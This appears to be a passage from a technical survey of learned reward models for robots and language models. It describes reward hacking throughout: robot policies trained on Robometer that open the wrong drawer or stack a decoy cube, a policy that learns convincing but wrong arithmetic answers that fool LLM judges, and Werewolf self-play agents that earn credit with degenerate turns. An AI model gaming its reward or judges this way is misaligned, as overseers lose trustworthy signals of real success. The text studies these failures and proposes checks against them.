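Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm to move a toy monkey onto a yellow towel and to pull out a drawer, two tasks that weren't in RoboReward's training data. The arm used a *diffusion policy*, which produces a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. The researchers left this policy unchanged and trained a second network to choose the starting noise, which steers the robot towards better movements among those it can already make.

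The researchers trained the robots with three different rewards. In one version, a person gave a reward of 1 for each success. In the other two, the reward was a progress score from either RoboReward-8B or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained partly on robot data.

| Reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
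| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between the person and RoboReward on the drawer is only two trials. Ten successes in 20 trials could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. But the gains over the starting policy are too large to be chance, and the robot made them without anyone scoring its attempts.

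Some of Gemini's errors were easy for a person to spot. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened the drawer. When the researchers asked it to describe the failed attempt, it wrote that the gripper's fingers had closed around the handle and pulled. The researchers suggest that the model fills in the usual course of events when the images don't clearly show what happened.

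Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts predicts how useful it will be in training. Their main evidence comes from the simulated tasks, where they took reward models from several stages of fine-tuning, measured each one's average error on held-out videos, and used each one to train policies. The correlation between accuracy and final policy performance was 0.83, so accuracy accounted for about 69% of the variation. The real-robot results fit this pattern, since RoboReward-8B was both more accurate and more useful than Gemini, but a comparison of only two models adds little evidence for a correlation.

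The result supports using such tests to discard bad reward models. It is weaker evidence about what else a policy learns from a good one, because the researchers measured only success. The box in their drawer task had only one drawer, so the task couldn't have revealed a preference for the wrong one.

### Robometer learns from comparisons

Progress scores are easy to assign to a successful video, because a developer can assume that progress rises steadily from start to finish. Failed videos are much harder to score, since a robot may pick up a marker, drop it and pick it up again. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore added comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues had used for Atari games. A comparison between a success and a failure is useful even if nobody knows how much progress the failure made.

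During training, Robometer receives an instruction and two videos, and predicts which video shows the instruction carried out better. Some pairs show a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. Others show two different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction. The rest pair a successful video with a version that runs partly backwards, as if the robot had undone its work. People didn't have to label any of these pairs for this comparison. Robometer also learns to estimate progress and the probability of success at each frame. Its training data contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, plus videos of people.

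The researchers tested Robometer on recordings from three institutions that none of the models had trained on. The models ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The measure was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. Robometer scored 0.64 and RoboReward-8B 0.47. A version of Robometer trained only on progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding recordings of real failures raised it to 0.64.

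Robometer also worked better than RoboReward-4B as a reward. In up to 45 minutes of training on a real arm, it raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the policy reached 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt as a success, and the robot learned to repeat the mistake.

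Robometer's training on mismatched instructions should have reduced this error. In a test that paired each video with the instructions for other tasks, Robometer gave a larger share of its reward to the correct pairs than the other models did. But two videos of different tasks, drawn from a million recordings, usually differ in much more than the object. A model can tell a person folding a towel from a robot opening a drawer without checking which drawer the robot opened.

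### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the reward models Robometer and RoboReward in a scene where the wrong object was within easy reach. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended up at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The researchers measured both distances in the simulator, while the reward models saw only eight camera frames and the instruction.

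The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, opened the wrong drawer in another 14.1%, and achieved little in most of the rest. The researchers trained copies of this policy on different rewards, with 5,040 attempts per run, and tested each copy on the same 512 starting conditions. One reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They later tested some policies on a real arm and a real cabinet of the same dimensions, without further training.

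| Reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Simulator's measurement | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's measurement raised success by 13.9 points, and its 1.6-point rise in wrong-object failures was well within the margin of error. Training on RoboReward-8B raised success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6, both worse than Robometer's results.

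Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs, and by at most 4.1 points in the five runs with the simulator's measurement. Three more runs of each kind, on a different machine, gave similar results. These figures leave out attempts in which the robot opened both drawers, because those count as successes. Including them, attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with the simulator's measurement.

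On the real robot, policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer nearly three times as often as the starting policy. Each figure in the table comes from 120 trials. The 14.2-point gap between Robometer and the simulator's measurement has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the gap is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. The difference in success between the two could easily be due to chance.

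In the Robometer runs, the reward and the success rate rose together, which is normally a sign that training is going well, but wrong-object failures also increased. The success rate is the obvious measure of true reward here, so these runs did not show the fall in true reward that marked over-optimisation in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

Changing the kind of score didn't help. The main runs used Robometer's probability of success, which is nearly a yes-or-no score, while RoboReward's score measures progress. Luo and colleagues also tried the procedure that Robometer's developers recommend, which rewards progress at every step and stops once the probability of success passes 0.6. With this procedure, wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points. In a related set of attempts, the stopping rule accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

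### Why good accuracy hid the problem

Luo and colleagues used *AUROC* to measure how well Robometer separated successful attempts from failed ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's 512 attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but only 0.539 when the researchers compared successes with wrong-object failures alone.

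The overall figure is an average over the different kinds of failure. Of the 424 failed attempts, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 failed in other ways, usually without making much progress. Robometer separated these other failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.914, and they made up 83% of the total:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would have fallen to zero, but the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. Fluri and colleagues had proved that a reward model can do well on a test and still mislead a policy. Their proof used cases that are rare in the test data, but wrong-object failures made up one attempt in seven here, and the average still didn't reveal them.

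To test whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named, the researchers rescored the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", scores fell almost to zero, so the kind of task clearly mattered. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged only 0.60. RoboReward-8B also gave higher scores to attempts that opened the wrong drawer.

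This is surprising for RoboReward, whose guidelines give the lowest score for handling the wrong object. In the drawer experiment, it gave wrong-object failures an average of about 4.8 out of 5, the same as successes. Its training data may explain this. Lee and colleagues had a model write instructions that the video would fail to satisfy. Instructions for the lowest score could describe a completely different task. For scores of 3 and 4, they told the model not to switch to a different object of the same kind, such as another cabinet door. The training data may therefore contain few examples in which a robot performed the right action on a neighbouring object.

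### When a failure grows

Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-object failures, 0.64 against 0.61. Most attempts were neither, and the average score over all attempts was only 0.32. As in the earlier example of the ticket-buying agent, both outcomes could therefore become more common by replacing low-scoring failures, without successes replacing wrong-object failures.

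Luo and colleagues derive a rule for this from the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for all attempts that could have ended that way. In the drawer task, this means every attempt, because any of them could have ended with the wrong drawer open.

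This replacement also appeared in a second experiment, which used a different starting policy and cabinet layout. After five Robometer runs, the researchers compared each attempt with the starting policy's attempt under the same conditions. They found that 302 ordinary failures had become successes and 189 had become wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes had become wrong-object failures.

The formula also roughly predicts how much more often each outcome occurs after training. The researchers reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until their average score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The actual increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can't account for movements the policy learns during training, which may be why it underestimated the failures.

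Stronger optimization against the reward can still lower success, as it did for the ticket agent. Luo and colleagues saw this in a simpler set-up, where the policy stayed fixed and training only changed the choice among 24 patterns of starting noise. In one run with GRPO, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

### A prediction made before training

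A rule fitted to one cabinet might not apply elsewhere, so Luo and colleagues used it to make predictions about a different task before any training. The simulated robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube of nearly the same red beside it as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position rather than by which one was the target. When the researchers swapped the cubes, it usually stacked the other one.

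The main alternative to stacking the decoy is therefore stacking the target. Robometer gave higher scores for stacking the cube in one of the two positions, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. When the decoy was in that position, stacks of the decoy averaged 0.67 and stacks of the target 0.55. The researchers predicted that training would make the robot stack the decoy more often, and the rate rose from 20% of attempts to 69%. Training on true success eliminated these failures.

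When the cubes swapped places, the target was in the position that Robometer favoured. The researchers predicted no increase in stacks of the decoy for this arrangement, or for a third in which the decoy was sometimes blue and Robometer could tell the cubes apart more easily. In both arrangements, these failures fell from 18% to zero, and the robot stacked the right cube in 88% and 84% of attempts, respectively. The same reward model was therefore very good or very bad for training, depending on where the cubes stood.

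The predictions are strong evidence for the rule, but they also show that applying it takes some judgement. In the swapped arrangement, stacks of the decoy averaged 0.52, well above the 0.34 average for all attempts. Anyone who relied on that comparison, as in the drawer task, would have predicted an increase that didn't happen. The researchers predicted correctly because they had studied how the policy chose a cube and knew that the two kinds of stack would compete.

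### A check that developers can run first

Developers can use this rule to test a reward model before training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they are compared with, training will probably make these failures more common.

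Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. Its predictions were correct for all nine, and they had made seven of them before training. All nine involved the drawer or the cubes, so the check's accuracy on other tasks is unknown. The check also pointed to a risk with real camera images. On videos of the starting policy at the real cabinet, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts.

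The check needs between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, about a tenth or less of what one training run uses. A simulator can label them, or a person can do it by watching the videos. The larger difficulty is that someone has to think of the failure beforehand. A check for opening the wrong drawer won't show whether the reward model also overrates a robot that opens the right drawer but breaks its handle.

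### Putting the other objects back

If the check gives a warning, stopping training early does not fix the problem. Wrong-object failures grew along with successes at every stage the researchers measured. They also tried subtracting the score that Robometer gave for the instruction naming the wrong drawer, but the resulting score ranked wrong-object failures above successes, because Robometer hardly distinguished between the two instructions. Training with no reward whenever another object moved cut successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts, because nearly every successful attempt had nudged another drawer by more than a millimetre.

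The repair that worked changes the images instead of the reward model. After each attempt, the system uses the simulator's saved states to put every object the instruction doesn't name back in its original position, then re-renders the eight camera frames and gives them to Robometer. If the robot wrongly pulled out the upper drawer, the new frames show the arm where it was during the attempt but the drawer in its starting position, so the attempt no longer looks like progress.

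Re-rendering cut the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and left the average for successes almost unchanged at 0.61. Wrong-object failures now scored below the average for all attempts, which was 0.27. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's measurement. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82% and the robot never stacked the decoy. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training. Rendering the images a second time without moving the objects back did not produce these improvements.

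This repair works without labelled attempts or retraining Robometer, but it needs a simulator that can save and change the position of every object. It also needs a clear list of the objects that the instruction names, which is easy to write for "open the middle drawer" and harder for "tidy the table". A robot that practises in a real kitchen can't use the repair, although a robot trained in simulation can keep the benefit when it moves to the real world, as the drawer trials showed.

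A developer with such a simulator could often write a programmatic reward instead, which worked equally well in the drawer task. Re-rendering is more useful when there are many tasks and listing the named objects is easier than defining success for each task. But re-rendering always puts the other objects back in their places, so a robot that opens the right drawer and knocks over a glass gets the same score as one that leaves the glass standing.

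### Training reward models on the right failures

Where no simulator is available, the reward model has to learn to distinguish successes from wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on examples in which a robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. With the second starting policy, they also trained a small classifier on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, including attempts by policies that had exploited a reward model. Using this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. But it works for only one task, and researchers built general reward models to avoid that kind of labelling.

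Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, offer further evidence that a model should learn from the failures of the policy it will judge. They ran a policy several times from the same starting position, collected pairs of successful and failed attempts, and trained a vision-language model to identify which of two frames showed more progress. On eight simulated kitchen tasks, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 54.7% for Gemini 3 and 50% for guessing. A version trained only on successes reached 88.6%, but its accuracy dropped by 26% when it had to compare a success with a failure.

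Sudhakar and colleagues used their model to choose between possible movements while the robot was working, not as a reward for training. This raised success on real tasks by an average of 11 points. It is an easier test of the model than training, because a policy trained on the model's scores could develop new kinds of failure. Developers would then have to keep collecting examples of those failures, as the Atari researchers did with new clips.

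## Self-play in which a language model judges its own answers

Robometer and RoboReward were separate models that stayed fixed while the robot's policy learned. When a task consists only of text, a language model can grade its own answers. This avoids building a second model, and the judge may improve along with the policy. But the policy and the judge are likely to make the same mistakes.

### A model that grades itself

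Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, were concerned that a frozen reward model trained on human preferences limits how good a policy can become. They had one model, Llama 2 70B, both write answers and grade them. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written conversations and 1,630 examples of grading. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and gave each answer three grades out of 5, with one point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades and trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-graded answer more likely relative to the lower-graded one.

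After two rounds of self-grading, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. However, its answers more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers. The researchers themselves also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. The model's grades agreed with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%. Mathematics benefited little, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the model would learn to exploit its own grades if training continued.

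### Agreement and confidence as rewards

Mathematics problems usually have a short final answer, so a model can reward itself without grading its answers. In *TTRL* (2025), the model attempts each problem many times, and every attempt that ends in the most common answer earns a reward of 1. Other methods reward confidence, for example by using the probability the model assigned to its own words.

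He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what a majority vote does to a single problem. Suppose the most common answer has probability p. The exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β then gives it the new probability:

p_new = p·exp(1/β) / (p·exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the probability of an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64% after one round, then to 83% and 93% after two more if each round starts from the result of the last. It rises by the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that training on a majority vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1.

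*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a majority vote can go wrong. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a vote over a small sample may not select that answer. If a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote of three attempts is wrong 35% of the time and a vote of 15 is wrong 21% of the time. If it picks the right one only 40% of the time, a larger vote is wrong more often than a smaller one.

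These rewards help at first. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found early gains comparable to those from training on true answers, before the model began to favour consistency over correctness. He and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 problems. Training on votes initially matched or beat training on true answers, but accuracy later fell while the model's answers became more consistent with one another. Their most stable settings only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps.

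When the confidence reward was the product of the probabilities of all the words in an answer, the model's answers became too short, because every extra word lowers the product. Averaging the model's uncertainty over the words removes the bias toward short answers, but the model could then raise its reward by repeating predictable text.

### Why votes help before they collapse

*TTRL* raised the share of correct majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2% for one Qwen model on a set of 500 problems. This share would not have changed if training only strengthened the most common answer to each problem. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the increase by considering whole batches of problems. All the problems change the same weights, and a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

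Correct votes tend to push the weights in a common direction, while the errors from wrong votes point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. With 256 problems, equal pushes in a common direction add up to 256 times a single push, but equal pushes in unrelated directions add up to only about 16 times (the square root of 256). The model can therefore use what it learns from the problems it gets right to correct its answers to others.

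To test this, Wilson and colleagues started with true labels and flipped some of them. Flipping 30% at random left the average direction of the update unchanged. When they flipped 31% by a rule that favoured short wrong answers over long right ones, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. Training with true answers still worked better than training with votes. After 20 steps, the share of correct majority answers on 500 test problems had risen from 74.7% to 84.5% with true answers and to 77.2% with votes.

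In experiments lasting 600 steps, He and colleagues found that training by voting remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to biases that affect every problem, such as a preference for a particular number.

In Ding's mathematical model, each problem has one parameter of its own, and all the problems share another. With N problems, each separate parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, while the shared one receives the signal from all of them. Adding problems therefore makes individual answers settle more slowly, but does not slow the growth of the shared bias. If the bias grows large enough before the individual answers settle, it pulls every problem towards the same answer. Halving the strength of the shared influence roughly quadruples the number of problems that training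 can handle. In experiments with a small Transformer, removing the shared direction prevented this collapse, and restoring it made the collapse return.

The two accounts are compatible because they cover different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues followed their model for only 20 steps, and its errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

One remedy for collapse is to take part of the reward from a source other than the current policy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) attributes collapse to rewards produced by the current policy and separates the reward from that policy. This can make training less effective, because Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen copy of the starting model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current model but much less useful for training.

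In *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) train agents that search for information. They group an agent's final answers by meaning and weight each group by its share of the attempts times an exponential of its support score, which measures how well the retrieved text supports the answer. Suppose five of eight attempts give an answer with a support score of 0.2, and the other three give an answer with a score of 0.8. If the exponential is exp(support), the weights are 0.625 × 1.22 = 0.76 and 0.375 × 2.23 = 0.83, so the minority answer gets more weight. In seven search tests, this method did better than label-free rewards based only on final answers, though misleading search results could still support a wrong answer.

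Self-judgement also works better when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He et al. tried the Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. A model that judged its own solutions began to exploit the judge after about 200 steps, but the judge's accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved rose throughout. By contrast, a judge that sees only the final answer to a school word problem has to solve the problem to check it.

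### More convincing wrong answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested self-judgement on GSM8K problems, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model answered in a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low. For each of 128 training problems per round, it wrote four answers and judged them without seeing the answer key, which Zhou used only to measure the results. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer an answer it had accepted to one it had rejected.

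On 1,319 test problems, the judge accepted 71.6% of answers before training and an average of 93.8% afterwards, over three runs. Accuracy barely changed, going from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The acceptance rate depends on the model's accuracy, the judge's *true-positive rate* (the share of correct answers it accepts) and its false-positive rate:

acceptance = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

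Before the model trained on the judge's verdicts, 20.9% of its answers were correct. The judge accepted 96.4% of the correct answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones, so its overall acceptance rate was 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716. Most of the answers it accepted were therefore wrong.

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

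gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

The second term can only reduce the gap, and the false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, the model's error rate. Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but with accuracy measured at the same time as acceptance, it is simple arithmetic and always holds. The experiments instead show how close training comes to it:

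| Test | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B model, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| 8B model, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4B model, normal reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4B model, questions about common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

With normal reasoning, the gap was much smaller, mainly because the model made fewer mistakes. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training. The negative gap in the last row means the judge accepted fewer answers than the model got right.

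### Other judges accepted the same mistakes

To test whether DPO inflates the judge's verdicts regardless of the reward, Zhou kept the training method and data the same but used the answer key as the reward. The gap then moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three points, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdict.

The policy might also have learned to exploit a quirk of its own judge, so Zhou gave the policy's answers to judges from other model families and to larger Qwen models. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one of the three training runs.

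| Judge | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The unanimous panel was stricter than any single judge, but it accepted 55% of wrong answers in this run and an average of 65% across all three runs. If its members had made independent errors, it would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47% of them. Ensembles of trained reward models had a similar weakness, because their members shared some errors.

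Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, averaged over three runs. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which played no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that were convincing to judges in general. These answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

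### Making the judge answer first

The judge's original prompt already included an instruction to solve each problem independently. Zhou tried a stronger prompt, with instructions to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain. After the policy's training, a judge with this prompt still accepted 71.9% of the policy's wrong answers to a sample of 128 problems. In a third version, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which it could still see, and could accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, about one wrong answer in the sample.

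Zhou concludes that a visible answer *anchors* the judge, pulling the judge's own solution towards that answer. This is plausible, but the third version also changed the rule for accepting an answer. A judge that must find an exact match has less room to be lenient than one that gives a score, so the order of the steps may not explain the whole drop.

When the judge solves the problem independently, it can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. Hiding the policy's answer from the judge worked about as well as making the judge commit to its own answer before seeing the policy's. With the policy's answer hidden, the judge accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones on the full test set.

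Zhou then repeated the training with the hidden-answer version as the reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers from the policy. The reward was therefore reliable, but accuracy still barely changed. The answer key had raised accuracy by only about three points, which suggests that the policy could not learn much in two short rounds of training.

### When committing first can fail

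The judge and the policy it checked were both Qwen3-4B, but the judge solved 93% of the problems itself, while the policy, with its reasoning switched off, solved 21%. In effect, the judge compared each answer with an answer key that was 93% correct. If the judge had solved only 21% of the problems, the bound would have allowed a false-positive rate of up to 79%. The actual rate might have been much lower, since two wrong solutions often give different answers, but the judge would also have rejected most of the correct answers.

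Results depend heavily on the judge's ability. In one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each programming problem, a judge picked one it approved of, and hidden software tests checked the choice. When the same model was the judge, its approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 59 percentage points. Making it write its own solution first widened the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, writing a solution first narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23. Having the judge write a solution first is therefore least reliable on problems it can't solve, which are often those where the policy also makes the most mistakes.

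Training did not always lead to exploitation, even with the ordinary judge. When Zhou repeated the school mathematics experiment with Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points without a gain in accuracy in three of five runs, and did not rise in the other two. All the trained models were small by 2026 standards, and the largest gaps came from switching off reasoning that developers would normally leave on. The results are good evidence that self-judgement can fail badly, but they don't show how often it fails in larger models that reason normally.

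The method also needs answers that a program can compare. If an agent's task is to find the cheapest morning train to Tver, the judge could search the timetable before looking at the agent's result. A request to plan a pleasant weekend there has many good answers, so the judge would have little reason to reject a plan just because it differs from its own.

### Self-play in conversation

Conversation seldom has a single right answer, but it suits self-play because one model can play every speaker. In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played both people in short social scenes from a test environment called SOTOPIA. In one scene, a seller wanted $2.00 a pound for apples and a buyer wanted to pay $1.50. The trained model, playing the seller, offered $1.80 with delivery if the buyer ordered in bulk.

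After each conversation, GPT-5, rather than the model being trained, scored both participants on seven criteria, including whether they had achieved their goals, seemed believable, kept their secrets and maintained the relationship. Each participant's reward was the sum of its scores. In 100 conversations with the original model, the trained model did better on the criteria used in training and improved even more on others, such as willingness to compromise. However, a GPT-5 model also graded this test, so a style that the judge scored highly during training could have raised the trained model's scores here too.

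Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on Werewolf, a game in which hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. Here the reward came from the game's rules, with 1 for the winning side and 0 for the losing side, reduced for players eliminated early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played their role.

Even this reward was not enough, because one team always wins, however badly both teams talk. Players on the winning side could repeat the game's instructions or mix languages and still receive credit. The game's rules didn't cover such faults, so the researchers used a learned judge, GPT-5, to check every turn and gave no positive reward for turns that failed. They also began with supervised training on good conversations and stopped reinforcement learning when too many turns failed the check. Without these measures, reward hacking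 quickly ruined the training.

A judge of the apple negotiation could commit to standards before reading the conversation, such as the lowest price at which the seller still makes a profit, or the facts each person must keep secret. Committing to an exact price wouldn't be useful, because a judge that wrote down $1.75 would have no good reason to reject a deal at $1.80. Zhou suggests rubrics fixed in advance and executable tests as future work for open-ended tasks, and Microsoft's Universal Verifier already writes its rubric before it is given the agent's attempt.

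Writing the standards first would stop the judge from choosing criteria to suit the conversation, but it would offer less protection than committing to a number. A program can compare two numbers, but the judge has to read the conversation to decide whether the seller "maintained the relationship", and a persuasive speaker could still influence that decision.

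## Rubric graders for professional and open-ended work

Medical advice, a research summary or a reply to a customer can be good in many ways, so a judge gains little by deciding on its own answer before grading. Developers often give the judge a *rubric*, or list of criteria, specific to each task, unlike SIMA 2's judge, which applied the same general rubric to every video.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

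Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something a good answer does and negative for a fault. The judge gives it a mark g of 1 if it applies to the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as a weighted share:

reward = (sum of w·g over positive criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria) / (sum of |w| over all criteria)

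Suppose a customer asks a computer shop whether a power supply can run a new graphics card. The rubric might give 5 points for saying the power supply is too weak, 3 for naming a suitable replacement, 2 for giving a delivery date, and −2 for promising a refund that the shop doesn't allow. Avoiding the refund mistake counts as 2 points earned, so a reply that says the power supply is too weak, gives a delivery date and promises no refund gets (5 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.75. A reply that does everything right except say the power supply is too weak still gets 0.58.

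Either experts or a language model can write the rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a model the question and a reference answer, and the model writes criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The model's instructions describe an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the answer, but if the criteria are combined in a weighted sum, the omission only lowers the score.

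*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites the main result of that work, which is that training on rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% compared with training on a judge's overall ratings. HealthBench is a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

### Reward models that write their own criteria

A general reward model can write its own criteria as it grades. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a model with 27 billion parameters. It reads a question and one or more answers, writes the principles that matter for that question, critiques the answers and scores each from 1 to 10.

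Asking a model for principles may not help. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o chose the better answer 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. Its accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores. They therefore trained DeepSeek-GRM by reinforcement learning, rewarding it with +1 when it gave its highest score to the answer the training data marked as best and −1 when it did not. The principles vary from run to run, so the system can grade the same answers several times and add up the scores.

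DeepSeek-GRM writes its grading principles after reading the answers it will grade, so the principles could fit whatever those answers contain, as early rubrics for Microsoft's Universal Verifier did.

### Choosing or building a reward for each task

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to pick a reward for each question. The agent can download a specialised reward model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face or write a program that checks the answer. Training with these rewards raised Qwen3-8B's average score on mathematics, code, translation and chat from 29.1 to 47.2. Using GPT-5 to judge every answer instead raised the score to 45.9 and took about five times as many GPT-5 tokens.

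Training Qwen3-8B with any of three fixed reward models cut its accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 32% to zero, because the model began to write its final answers in the format of a different dataset. RLAR avoided this failure, but its agent relies on developers' published descriptions of their reward models, and those descriptions may be outdated or misleading. The researchers tested RLAR only on text tasks, not on agents.

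Huawei's *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is for agents that do office work. It gives the example of a weekly report that lists a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. A script that checks only whether the file exists would pass the report, and a judge might too. Reward Engine builds a check that recalculates the rate from the source data.

Before using its checks, the system looks for errors in them with examples that should pass, examples that should fail and near misses. It accepts a repair only if every verdict that was correct before stays correct, and then freezes the checks. Other language models label these examples, so a wrong label can make a wrong verdict permanent.

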